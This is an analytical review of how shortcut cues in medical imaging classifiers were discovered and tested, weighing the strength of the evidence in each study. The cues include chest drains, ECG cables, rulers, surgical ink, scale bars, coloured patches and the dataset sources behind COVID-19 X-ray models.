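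Olesen and colleagues also linked drains to a performance gap between men and women. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed unequally for the two sexes even after training on equal numbers of each, and one had ruled out breast shadows as the reason. In the CheXpert sample, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a model that relied on drains would produce more false alarms among men. AUCs for men and women differed significantly in an ordinary test set (p < 0.001) but not after the team equalised the share of drains (p > 0.1). The groups of images also differed in other diseases, so drains may not be the whole explanation.

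### The cost of looking

It took a radiologist to think of looking for drains, but others could count them in thousands of images. For the CheXpert study, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned from published guides what drains look like. They labelled images separately, discussed their disagreements and discarded the images they could not agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. For *NEATX*, Eriksen and Damgaard, also data science students, later labelled about 3,500 NIH images for drains and 1,000 images from the Spanish collection PadChest for four types of tube.

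Olesen and colleagues note that non-experts and experts agreed well on the images both had labelled, but caution that discarding the disputed images leaves an easier and less representative sample. In the NIH labels they used, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with pneumothorax had a drain, much lower than Oakden-Rayner's figure of 80%.

Automatic labelling takes less work than labelling by hand but is less reliable. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* used the students' CheXpert labels to train a drain detector, which had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images. To limit errors, the researchers kept only images that the detector scored below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of scores on their validation images.

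Pedersen and colleagues used automatic labels for every NIH image without pneumothorax, and these may not be accurate enough for the purpose. According to the labels, 10,494 of the 22,931 such test images (46%) show a drain, more than twice the proportion in the CheXpert sample. The network that produced them was trained only on pneumothorax patients, so it may detect drains too often in everyone else. However, the errors the team noticed were missed drains. Of the five standout images printed in the paper, three contained a small drain although they were labelled as having none, and the other two were a plain grey rectangle and an X-ray of a skull from PadChest. Because these images were standouts, the three errors don't imply an error rate of 60%, but the team found them in a few minutes of looking, and the AUCs had not revealed these faults.

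The larger limitation is that people find only what they can recognise. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon write that an audit catches only effects large enough to stand out in a sample one person can look through. Drains were easy to find because most of the pneumothorax images had one. A feature present in 2% of cases would appear about once in 50 images, and few people would look into it.

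The alternative is to list the important subgroups in advance and label them all, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. But such a list can always grow longer. A well-known skin disease dataset had more than 2,000 diagnostic categories and still left out visual subgroups that matter, and similar models have failed when there was marker ink on the skin. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon propose that professional bodies draw up short lists of high-risk subgroups, and that regulators require developers to report results for each one. The maker of a pneumothorax detector would then have to report its performance on patients without chest drains.

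Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, some of whom worked on the CheXpert replication, have proposed a living review, a continually updated record of public datasets and the shortcuts and other artefacts found in them. Such a record can only include what people have already noticed, but it would have saved later teams some work, since knowledge of the drains spread through a blog post and a handful of papers.

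### Can software find the weak subgroup?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They used k-means clustering to group images with similar features, as computed by the pneumothorax model. They found drains in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, so a person looking through the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference.

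The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The team already knew that their model was weak on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall), but the clusters barely separated those cases, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other. In both datasets, the team was checking the clusters against subgroups that people had already found.

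Olesen and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, known as slice discovery. It reduces the model's features to 128 numbers per image, clusters the diseased and healthy cases separately, and ranks the clusters by the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true label. For pneumothorax it recovered the drains, but the researchers had drain labels to hand and say that earlier work helped to suggest the hypothesis. (As worded, their description of which clusters had more drains is the reverse of what a drain shortcut would produce. This is probably a slip, given the higher scores they found for images with drains.)

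Atelectasis was a better test because the researchers had no such hint. When they looked through the clusters where the model performed best and worst, they noticed that many patients were wearing ECG cables, the leads of a heart monitor. They then labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The model did well when cables and disease occurred together and badly when they did not, as would be expected if it were using the cables as a shortcut.

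Olesen and colleagues describe the heart-monitor cables as a previously unknown shortcut, and this is the best candidate for a shortcut that automatic subgroup discovery found first. The software gave the first clue by narrowing thousands of images to a few informative groups. People who were not radiologists then identified the cables, so clustering can apparently replace some of the expertise that the 2017 review required. But the team did not prove that a model uses the cables, because they did not erase them or compare patients who were otherwise alike. Patients on heart monitors tend to be sicker and are more likely to be X-rayed in bed, and a model could be responding to either of those instead.

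*Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method, CAPRA, for finding subgroups when hospital records lack the information to define them. A person still has to look at the images in each group the software returns and identify what they have in common. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge that drains and cables were easier to identify because both are visible, and that other features may not be.

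## Who found the rulers and ink marks in skin cancer models?

The people who found them were mostly doctors, who had put the marks there themselves. A dermatologist who holds a ruler against a worrying mole, or draws on the skin before an operation, knows that such marks tend to accompany suspicious lesions. As with chest drains, the first clue came from knowledge of clinical work. But skin marks are much easier to add or remove than chest drains, and researchers tested some of these marks with controlled edits, which the drain studies lacked.

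Accounts of these cases often confuse three kinds of mark. A ruler is a separate object held beside the lesion. A scale bar is a printed measuring scale that appears in many images taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin), and its design varies by manufacturer. Surgical ink, usually gentian violet, is applied to the skin itself. The best measurements of how these marks affect models are for ink and scale bars, although the best-known story is about rulers.

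### The ruler story

In January 2017, researchers at Stanford University announced a network that could classify skin lesions about as well as dermatologists. They had trained it on about 130,000 images, according to *Stanford’s Artificial Intelligence Is Nearly as Good as Your Dermatologist* (Mukherjee, 2017). Roberto Novoa, the Stanford dermatologist who had suggested the project, later told The Daily Beast, a news site, that the team had run into a problem with rulers. The interview probably dates from the same year, since it gives the date of the team's *Nature* paper as "in February", without a year.

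Novoa explained that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them. It was the reporter who wrote that a ruler in the picture made the model more likely to call a lesion malignant.

The second source is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), a letter to a dermatology journal replying to two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of automated classification tools. It uses rulers as an example of what can go wrong when photographs aren't standardised. It reports that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant in the team's dataset. Alex (2023) reprinted the passage in *AI and the ruler* on the blog Weird Universe. Novoa is one of the letter's five authors, so the interview and the letter count as one source.

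Neither account reports how many images had rulers, how large the effect was or how anyone noticed it. The letter's words "noted" and "appeared" suggest that somebody saw a pattern while looking through the model's outputs, but that is a guess.

The observation as worded is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because it could be true of a perfect classifier that ignored rulers. Suppose 60 of 100 images with a ruler show cancer, and 20 of 100 images without one. A perfect classifier would call 60% of the first group malignant and 20% of the second, so it would be "more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". To show that the ruler matters, the team would have had to compare benign lesions with and without rulers, or paste a ruler into an image and see whether the score rose. They may have done so, but neither the interview nor the passage in the letter mentions it.

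Later versions of the story make stronger claims. Alex quotes one that says a closer look at the model's "saliency methods" revealed that a ruler was the most influential feature in its predictions. The original accounts mention neither this method of discovery nor a ranking of features. *Ruler* (2024), a doctor's blog post, describes the network as a ruler detector that outputs "cancer" whenever a ruler is present. The original claim was only that a ruler made that output more likely.

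The story is still plausible, because Novoa and his colleagues knew their data and the association they describe is the kind that networks exploit. Other researchers have since run a suitable test on a different model. The supplement to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes how they pasted two rulers that were common in their training images onto every test image and measured the absolute change in the classifier's output. That change indicates how sensitive the model is to a ruler, but not whether the ruler shifts the output towards cancer.

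### The same moles with and without ink

Dermatologists in Heidelberg ran the first thorough test of how a mark affects a model. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial network that was already approved as a medical device in Europe. It was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (close-ups taken with a dermatoscope).

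Doctors routinely mark suspicious lesions with gentian violet, and the team wanted to know whether the ink affected the diagnosis. Between August and November 2018, they photographed 130 lesions, each with and without ink. Of these, 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas. They then made a third set by cropping the images tightly around the lesion to remove the ink. The first column of figures below shows the published specificities converted into numbers of moles.

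| Images | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 58 | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Because the lesions were the same, differences between patients can't explain the increase, although they might in a subgroup test that compares treated and untreated patients.

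The two photographs of each lesion could have differed slightly in other ways, such as angle or zoom. In a later poster, *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues ran 2,744 images of 385 lesions, with ordinary variations in zoom and rotation, through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier from the same line of research. The predicted class changed in 7.5% of repeat images. In the ink study, it must have changed for at least 41 of the 107 moles (38%), so ordinary variation between photographs is not a plausible alternative explanation.

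The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only undone the effect of the ink, false alarms should have returned to about 17, but they fell to 3. Cropping also removes hair and surrounding skin and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and some of this evidently helped the network. The evidence that ink matters therefore comes from the first two rows.

The AUC changed little because ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles. But the threshold for a positive result did not change, and many harmless moles now exceeded it. A study that reported only the AUC would have made the ink seem like a minor problem. In a clinic that marks some lesions and not others, the ranking would probably suffer more, because inked moles could score higher than unmarked melanomas.

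Winkler and colleagues also made heat maps, which indicated that the blue markings were associated with the false alarms. The maps could not have been the first clue, because the team must have suspected the ink before deciding to photograph every lesion with and without it. Their conclusion did not depend on whether such maps are reliable.

### Six scale bars

The Heidelberg group next studied scale bars in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021). They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, by then trained on more than 150,000 images, and again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas, probably the same ones. This time they digitally added scale bars in six designs from different manufacturers, so each lesion appeared once without a bar and six times with one. This comparison is cleaner than the one with ink because everything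 outside the bar is identical.

Without a bar, the network had a specificity of 87.9%, a sensitivity of 87.0% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, raising the number of false alarms among the 107 harmless moles from 13 to between 60 and 107.

Sensitivity did not change significantly with any of the bars and never exceeded 95.7%. Even with the worst bar, when the network called every mole a melanoma, it still missed at least one real melanoma. Two of the bars also significantly lowered the AUC, which measures how well the network ranks melanomas above moles. One of them lowered it to 0.520, barely better than guessing, whereas ink had left the ranking mostly intact.

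The other two scale bar designs did not significantly reduce specificity. The network was evidently responding to how particular bars look rather than to measurement in general, as it might have if it had learned that doctors measure dangerous lesions. The group recommended keeping scale bars out of images meant for such a network unless its makers had taken specific measures against the problem.

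### Sensitivity to a mark and its cause

These two studies show that the marks change the network's diagnosis, but not why. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been especially common in the melanoma images used for training, leading the network to associate it with the disease. That would make ink a true shortcut, but they did not measure this.

Ink could also raise the score in other ways. Dermatologists regard several colours within one mole, including blue, as a possible warning sign, and a network that had learned this legitimate rule might misidentify violet ink as pigment. A network trained on few images containing ink might also respond to it erratically. Neither would be a shortcut, although the patient with a harmless mole would get the same wrong result.

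A scale bar looks less like pigment than ink does, so the network is less likely to have mistaken it for pigment. The differences between designs could arise if one manufacturer's bar was common in images from a clinic that contributed many melanomas. The bar could then identify the clinic, much as a metal token can identify a hospital. The differences could also arise if some bars were less similar than others to what the network saw in training. Adding more bars to more moles would not show which explanation is right. That would require counting the marks in the training images, or removing them and training the network again.

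### Coloured patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains the public archive that most skin cancer models learn from, and many of its images contain a brightly coloured oval patch near the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

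A rule that calls a lesion benign if the image contains a patch and suspicious otherwise would have an AUC of about 0.73 on these images. The patches appear in nearly half the benign images, so people could notice them without a heat map, but researchers disagree about what they are. Nauta and colleagues describe them as colour calibration charts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, also call them band-aids.

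Rieger and colleagues used the patches to demonstrate a training method that penalises a network for giving importance to regions its designers have ruled out. They located the patches automatically by looking for segments whose colour differed from skin. To illustrate the problem, which they had already identified, they published heat maps in which an ordinary network attends to the patches and theirs does not.

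On test images without patches, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.87, only slightly below the 0.88 of a network trained without any patch images. Both scored 0.93 on the full test set. The second network could not have learned from its training data that patches mean benign, yet its score rose about as much when the test set included them. The lesions beside patches may be unusually easy to recognise as harmless, or any network may tend to classify a large bright oval as benign. In either case, the higher score on the full test set is not evidence that a network learned the shortcut.

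Nauta and colleagues trained a standard classifier on ISIC images, then used a second network to paint artificial skin over the patches in benign test images. The classifier became less confident that some of these lesions were benign, so it had partly relied on the patches. They also pasted patches into images of malignant lesions and kept the 361 images in which the patch didn't cover any of the lesion. With the patches added, the classifier mistook significantly more of these cancers for benign lesions, which is a more dangerous error than the false alarms caused by ink.

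Painting over part of an image could itself change a classifier's predictions. The team tested this by painting artificial skin over random ovals in images that had no patch and comparing the predictions before and after. Other researchers have altered skin images more extensively, by generating counterfactual versions, in an audit described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

The evidence for a shortcut is stronger for the patches than for ink or scale bars, because the association in the training data is known and the edits show that a model trained on those data uses it. Nauta and colleagues also painted over the patches in the training images and retrained the classifier, and they report that this removed the bias. Such an experiment can connect a model's behaviour to its training data.

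The real-world risk is less certain. No malignant image in the archive has a patch, so researchers had to create the dangerous combination artificially. The shortcut would matter in a clinic that places such patches beside lesions before knowing the diagnosis.

These marks now appear on checklists. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which presents a method for auditing models, lists rulers, scale bars, ink, band-aids and coloured patches among its spurious concepts for skin images.

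### Covering the lesion

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without having a particular mark in mind. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested how well networks could classify skin images with the lesion removed. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Next they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the outline but still revealed the lesion's size. Finally, they made every rectangle at least 250 pixels wide and high in images of 299 by 299 pixels, so it usually covered about 70% of the picture. At each step they trained and tested new networks on the altered images.

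Even at the last step, the networks did much better than chance. As a check, the team trained a network on blank images, and its AUC was 0.50, as expected. They concluded that dataset bias was inflating the scores and left the exact causes to later work.

Because the networks were trained on images without lesions, they could only use what remained. The experiment shows that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. This makes it closer to an attribute prediction test than to a controlled edit. But the finding, like the one about the ruler, became more specific when it was retold. Nauta and colleagues cite the study as having found that skin classifiers rely on coloured patches.

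Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) ran a follow-up experiment that helps show which parts of the images held the information. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, they replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so the surroundings were the same in every picture. The table gives the AUCs for 2,594 ISIC images.

| What the network could see of the lesion | Real surroundings | Averaged surroundings |
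|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black rectangle fitted to the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black rectangle of at least 250 × 250 pixels | 0.711 | 0.598 |

In the third row of the right-hand column, the images differ only in the size and position of a black rectangle. A network given only this information still had an AUC of 0.67. Part of this performance is legitimate, because melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, though the images were taken at different magnifications and so give only a rough idea of size. Even the largest rectangles did not hide size and position completely, which is why the last figure is 0.598 rather than 0.50.

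The 2019 paper's comparison of its networks with dermatologists means little, because the 157 dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images in a separate study. The paper emphasized that networks that could not see the lesion outperformed the dermatologists, whose AUC was 0.67. A network shown a black rectangle in place of the lesion also matched that score.

The gap between 0.711 and 0.598 is a better sign that the surroundings contain information of their own. In the top row, where the lesion is fully visible, the real surroundings add less, about 0.05. Some of that could be genuine medical evidence, since a doctor may learn something about the patient from the skin around a lesion.

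Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artefacts by hand in the same ISIC images: rulers, ink, patches, hair, dark corners, and the bubbles and edges of the gel used in dermoscopy. Separate networks could detect each artefact, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.98. But none had more than a modest correlation with malignancy, so neither rulers nor ink would have been a powerful shortcut, at least in this part of the archive.

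Saliency maps did not help either. One method failed on the network's complicated architecture, and another produced maps too coarse to be useful. The team thought a network might combine many weak cues but was more likely to use differences in equipment and procedure too subtle for people to see.

They also built "trap sets", in which the artefacts are correlated with one diagnosis in the training images and the opposite one in the test images. AUC on the test images fell to about 0.5. The team had strengthened the correlations on purpose, so this shows only that a network will use these artefacts when they predict the diagnosis strongly enough.

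Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispute that the archive is badly biased. They hid the signs that dermatologists look for, one at a time, and retrained two networks on each version. The better network had an AUC of 0.967 with all the signs visible, and between 0.945 and 0.972 with asymmetry, borders, colour or size hidden. The lesion's silhouette alone gave an AUC of 0.802. They conclude that networks learn the recognised signs of melanoma, and that the others are enough when one is missing.

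Their best evidence comes from the test that hid lesion size by rescaling every image so that the lesion filled 80% of the frame. This usually cropped out much of the surrounding skin, along with any ruler or patch in it. The AUC did not fall, so a network trained on whole images seems to need the surroundings much less than the lesion-removal experiments might suggest.

However, their data contain a possible shortcut that cropping would not remove. They combined the ISIC collections from 2019, in which 17.8% of the 25,331 images show melanoma, and from 2020, in which 1.8% of 33,126 do. By the same formula as for the hospitals, a rule that used only the year of an image's collection would have an AUC of about 0.75. If the two collections differ in colour or texture, as the public chest X-ray collections do, a network could identify the collection from the lesion alone. Calculating a separate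 AUC for each year's images would show how much of the 0.967 depended on this shortcut.

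## How were the dataset cues in COVID-19 X-ray models exposed?

In the first COVID-19 datasets, the collection an X-ray came from predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly, a stronger link than in the combined skin archive, where an image's collection year predicted it fairly well. Anyone could work this out from the published descriptions of the data, and one team warned of the danger in writing by April 2020. It took longer to show that models relied on the source and to find out which features identified it.

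### Two halves from different places

When the pandemic began, there was no public set of COVID-19 X-rays for training a model. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and Dao, 2020) describes a collection of already public images, taken from websites where doctors share cases and from the PDFs of journal articles. By 25 March it held 123 frontal X-rays. The paper's table lists 100 X-rays of COVID-19, 22 of other serious lung conditions such as SARS, and none of healthy lungs. Teams training a COVID-19 detector therefore had to get normal X-rays from another source.

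Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) list the sources of their images in *COVID-Net*, which describes an open-source detector of the same name from the University of Waterloo and the company DarwinAI. The detector's dataset, COVIDx, combined five public collections. All 8,066 patients without pneumonia came from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition dataset, which consists of X-rays from the same NIH archive that Zech and colleagues used. All 266 patients with COVID-19 came from the other four collections. Only Cohen's collection supplied images of both COVID-19 and other kinds of pneumonia.

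A rule that ignores the X-ray and reports COVID-19 unless the image comes from the RSNA would catch all 358 COVID-19 images. Its only false alarms would be the other pneumonias from Cohen's collection. If the 13,617 images without COVID-19 included 29 of these, the count as of April 2020, the rule would have an AUC of 0.999.

COVID-Net detected 91.0% of the COVID-19 cases in its internal test, and 98.9% of its positive calls were correct. Classifying the images by their source alone would give an even better result, so these scores cannot show whether the network recognised the disease.

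### A warning in April 2020

In *Unveiling COVID-19 from Chest X-ray with deep learning*, Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues (2020) predicted the problem without heat maps, from the way other teams had built their datasets. Most had taken positive images from Cohen's collection and negative ones from elsewhere. They warned that a network could learn whatever distinguishes the collections, such as a label in the corner, a medical device, the scanner's settings or the patients' age. Zech and colleagues had already shown that a network can identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost without error, and in these datasets an image's source was nearly enough to determine its diagnosis.

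The team also measured the effect using X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from one hospital, which the public datasets lacked. In the second half of March 2020, they collected 447 X-rays from 386 patients in Turin, all of whom had a fever or respiratory symptoms and had taken a swab test. Because uninfected patients were the minority, the team tried adding negative images from public collections, as other groups were doing. One of these came from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China.

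The table shows how ResNet-18, a standard network, performed after training on the Turin and Guangzhou images together. Every test used the same infected patients from Turin and changed only the uninfected patients.

| Uninfected patients in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Turin and Guangzhou | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Turin only | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Turin and RSNA | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The network had learned to recognise the Guangzhou images and called most other people infected, including 82% of the uninfected patients in Turin. The specificity of 0.94 is possible only if the Guangzhou images far outnumbered the uninfected Turin ones in that test, although the paper lists 45 of each. Before training, the team had evened out the brightness of every image and removed everything outside the lungs, but neither step hid the source. However, the network could have been using age, since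 a child's lungs differ from an adult's.

Tartaglione and colleagues then tested COVID-Net, whose developers had released the trained model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.85 on 15 images from Cohen's collection and 0.55 on 135 images from Turin. In Turin, it found only about 11 of the 90 infected patients and wrongly flagged one uninfected patient. A ResNet-18 that the team had trained on Cohen's collection found 82 of the 90 but also wrongly flagged 36 of the 45 uninfected patients.

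A shortcut may not explain all of COVID-Net's drop, because some infected people have clear lungs. A study that the team cites put the sensitivity of chest X-rays for COVID-19 at 69%, which is still far above COVID-Net's 12%.

### Hiding the lungs

In the same year, Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network needed to see the lungs. They blacked out the centre of every X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on the rest of the image. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reports that these networks identified the source collection with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.9997, and predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. The two tasks would have been identical if each collection had contained only one diagnosis. The lower score presumably comes from a test that weakened the link between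 source and diagnosis, for example by using a collection left out of training.

This experiment needs no explanation tool because the experimenters had removed most of the medical evidence from the images, so a near-perfect score had to come from something else. Interpreting a saliency map, by contrast, requires trusting that it correctly shows what the network used. The test is also easy enough to run on any dataset before publishing a model.

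The test shows that X-rays with the centre blacked out still contain information about their source, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. The same limitation applies to the test in which Bissoto and colleagues placed black rectangles over skin lesions. The X-ray test also doesn't show whether the network recognised a printed marker, the position of the shoulders or the darkness of the border. A low score would not have ruled out dataset cues, because blacking out the centre also removes any trace of the source within the lungs.

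Nanni later joined a team that did the reverse, keeping only the lungs. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) report an AUC of 0.9 for recognising COVID-19 in X-rays from a source not used in training, much better than the Turin results would suggest. But if only the COVID-19 images came from a new source, the network could still have recognised the negatives by their familiar source. The team concludes that a strong bias from the image sources remains even when a network is given only the lungs.

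### Swapping the sources

The best evidence that networks use an image's source comes from reversing it. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) started with two datasets. The first, BIMCV, comes from a single databank covering 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain and contains both infected and uninfected patients. The team kept only X-rays taken on the same day as a laboratory test for the virus. The second was a later version of COVIDx, in which all the negative images still came from the RSNA and the positive ones from five other collections.

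The team then made two mixed datasets, one with Valencia's infected patients and COVIDx's uninfected ones, and the other with COVIDx's infected patients and Valencia's uninfected ones. They trained four standard networks on each of the two original and two mixed datasets. Each test set had 300 infected and 300 uninfected cases, so guessing would give a precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) of about 0.5. The table shows the range across the four networks.

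| Training data | Test data | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia | Valencia | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Valencia | COVIDx | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.98 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDx | Valencia | 0.56–0.61 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Valencia infected, COVIDx uninfected | Same mixture | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Valencia infected, COVIDx uninfected | Opposite mixture | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
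| COVIDx infected, Valencia uninfected | Same mixture | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
| COVIDx infected, Valencia uninfected | Opposite mixture | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

Networks trained on Valencia alone performed about equally on both test sets, though their performance was mediocre. Networks trained on any dataset with separate sources appeared excellent, but their performance fell when the sources changed.

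Dhont and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the networks missed at least 276 of 300 infected patients. The networks in the other reversal had higher sensitivity, at 0.42 to 0.80. But their precision figures imply that they also flagged roughly 280 to 300 of the 300 *uninfected* patients from Valencia, so they were just as wrong about Valencia as those in the last row.

Both results make sense if the networks classified X-rays by source. A network trained with Valencian X-rays only as positive examples classified Valencian patients as infected, and one trained with them only as negative examples classified them as healthy. The rest of each opposite mixture came from collections absent from the network's training data, and its predictions for those were mixed. Unfamiliar scanners or mild disease could reduce a network's accuracy to chance, but they would not make its predictions for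 the same hospitals flip with the training labels. Zech and colleagues had used the same reasoning when they moved the pneumonia cases from one hospital to the other.

The team downloaded the fifth network, a successor to COVID-Net, already trained on COVIDx. Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-Net CXR-2*, had reported a sensitivity of 95.5% and a precision of 97.0%. They had trained it on 19,203 X-rays from patients in at least 51 countries, a dataset they presented as the largest and most diverse of its kind. On the Valencian images, the network's sensitivity was 41% and its precision 55%. The dataset's diversity had not helped, because the images of infected and uninfected patients still came from different collections.

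These drops probably overstate the effect of the shortcut. Many of the infected patients in Valencia may have had mild disease with no visible signs, and even networks trained on Valencian images found no more than 71% of them.

### Which features gave the source away?

Measuring how much a network relies on an image's source does not show which features the network uses to recognise that source. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) is the best-known attempt to identify them. According to the University of Washington's Allen School, where the team worked, they expected a problem because there were so few images of the new disease. They call it worst-case confounding, in which one dataset supplies all the positive cases and another all the negative ones. Janizek points out that the usual corrections for a confounder do not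 work when the dataset and the diagnosis are perfectly associated.

The team trained networks in the same way as the published studies and tested them on X-rays from a second dataset. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* puts the number of models in the hundreds. Other groups had published instructions rather than trained networks, and the same instructions can produce different networks. The Allen School says accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. Physics World reports that the researchers decided to pinpoint the shortcuts after seeing such drops. If both accounts are right, the researchers first suspected shortcuts from reasoning about the datasets, and the external test strengthened that suspicion before they used explanation tools.

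Saliency maps highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the image and the patient's diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them. The team also used a generator to make X-rays of uninfected patients look infected and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the detectors. When the researchers swapped the written text between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients, they found that the detectors' performance depended on the text. The evidence about the metal token at Mount Sinai lacked a controlled edit like this. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so it is hard to tell whether text was a major cue or one of many.

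DeGrave and colleagues have a good case for using such tools. Developers can't learn from an external test what to remove, and they can find dozens of candidates in the dataset's description. The team used the tools to narrow these to a few it could test.

The dataset description can also be falsely reassuring. The team's second dataset came from a single region, so people would have expected less confounding, yet networks trained on it also did much worse on outside data. The external test revealed this, and the accounts do not credit a heat map with revealing it first. Data from a single region can still be confounded, since one hospital might supply most of the positives and another most of the negatives. The researchers advise every participating institution to collect both positive and negative cases.

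COVID-Net had already passed an audit with an explanation tool, which complicates their argument for such tools. Wang and colleagues used a tool called GSInquire to mark the image areas behind the network's decisions. The marks were mainly in the lungs, and the team concluded that the network was not relying on improper information such as symbols or objects outside the body. Pavlova and colleagues repeated the audit for the later version, with two radiologists reviewing selected cases, and reached the same conclusion. They had also cropped the top 8% of every image to remove text.

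One explanation, from Janizek, is that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and its problems become clear only after looking at many. Alternatively, GSInquire may have been right about the location, and the network may have recognised the source from the lung area, as Dack and Dai's networks could.

Dhont and colleagues found evidence for this second explanation. They conclude that the bias came from overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, rather than from text. In saliency maps of the four networks they had trained, the most influential areas often lay outside the lungs, including places where text and symbols tend to appear, so the maps alone would have suggested that text was the cause. But when the team blacked out everything outside the lungs and retrained the networks, their scores on COVIDx hardly changed (precision 0.95 to 0.98, sensitivity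 0.80 to 0.87), and they still did much worse on the Valencian images.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The team trained new networks on the masked images, so it shows only that a network can succeed on COVIDx without text. A network trained on images with text may still use it, as the text swaps in Washington suggest. Something outside the lungs had apparently been misleading two of the four networks, which found noticeably more of the infected patients in Valencia after masking (64% instead of 48%, and 71% instead of 55%) without losing precision.

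Networks trained only on Valencian images also had maps that highlighted areas outside the lungs, although their performance was stable across the two test sets. Dhont and colleagues take this as a sign that passing an external test may not be enough. That may be true, but the maps are weak evidence, since they differed greatly between networks with similar scores.

### How common was the flaw?

Roberts and colleagues searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that described a machine learning model for COVID-19 that used X-rays or CT scans. They read 319 in full and kept the 61 that documented their methods well enough to examine in detail. The version published in 2021 covers 62 papers, according to the University of Cambridge, which led the review.

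Sixteen of the 61 papers used the Guangzhou images as a control group, commonly without mentioning that these patients were children aged one to five. The proportion among X-ray studies must be higher, because the Guangzhou images are X-rays and many of the 61 papers dealt only with CT scans. Roberts and colleagues judged that the choice of patients created a high risk of bias in 45 of the papers and an unclear risk in another 10. They did not count how many papers took infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so 16 is best read as a minimum for that number.

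The review applied data inspection to a whole literature. The reviewers read papers and did not test the models, so they could count the studies that were open to a shortcut but not the models that used one. Roberts went further in the university's announcement, saying that the only useful thing such a model could do was tell children from adults. Tartaglione's results with the Guangzhou images make this plausible for a model trained on them, but nobody had run that test on the 16. According to the announcement, none of the more than 300 models was suitable for clinical use, although the team had excluded most of them for poor documentation without judging their quality.

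An external test would have exposed many of these models, but 47 of the 61 papers reported only internal tests. Even a test that looked external might not be, because people kept repackaging the same images. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists two datasets that other groups made by re-annotating images from Cohen's collection. Roberts and colleagues call datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name "Frankenstein datasets". In one of the 13 papers with an external test, the test collection already contained both training datasets.

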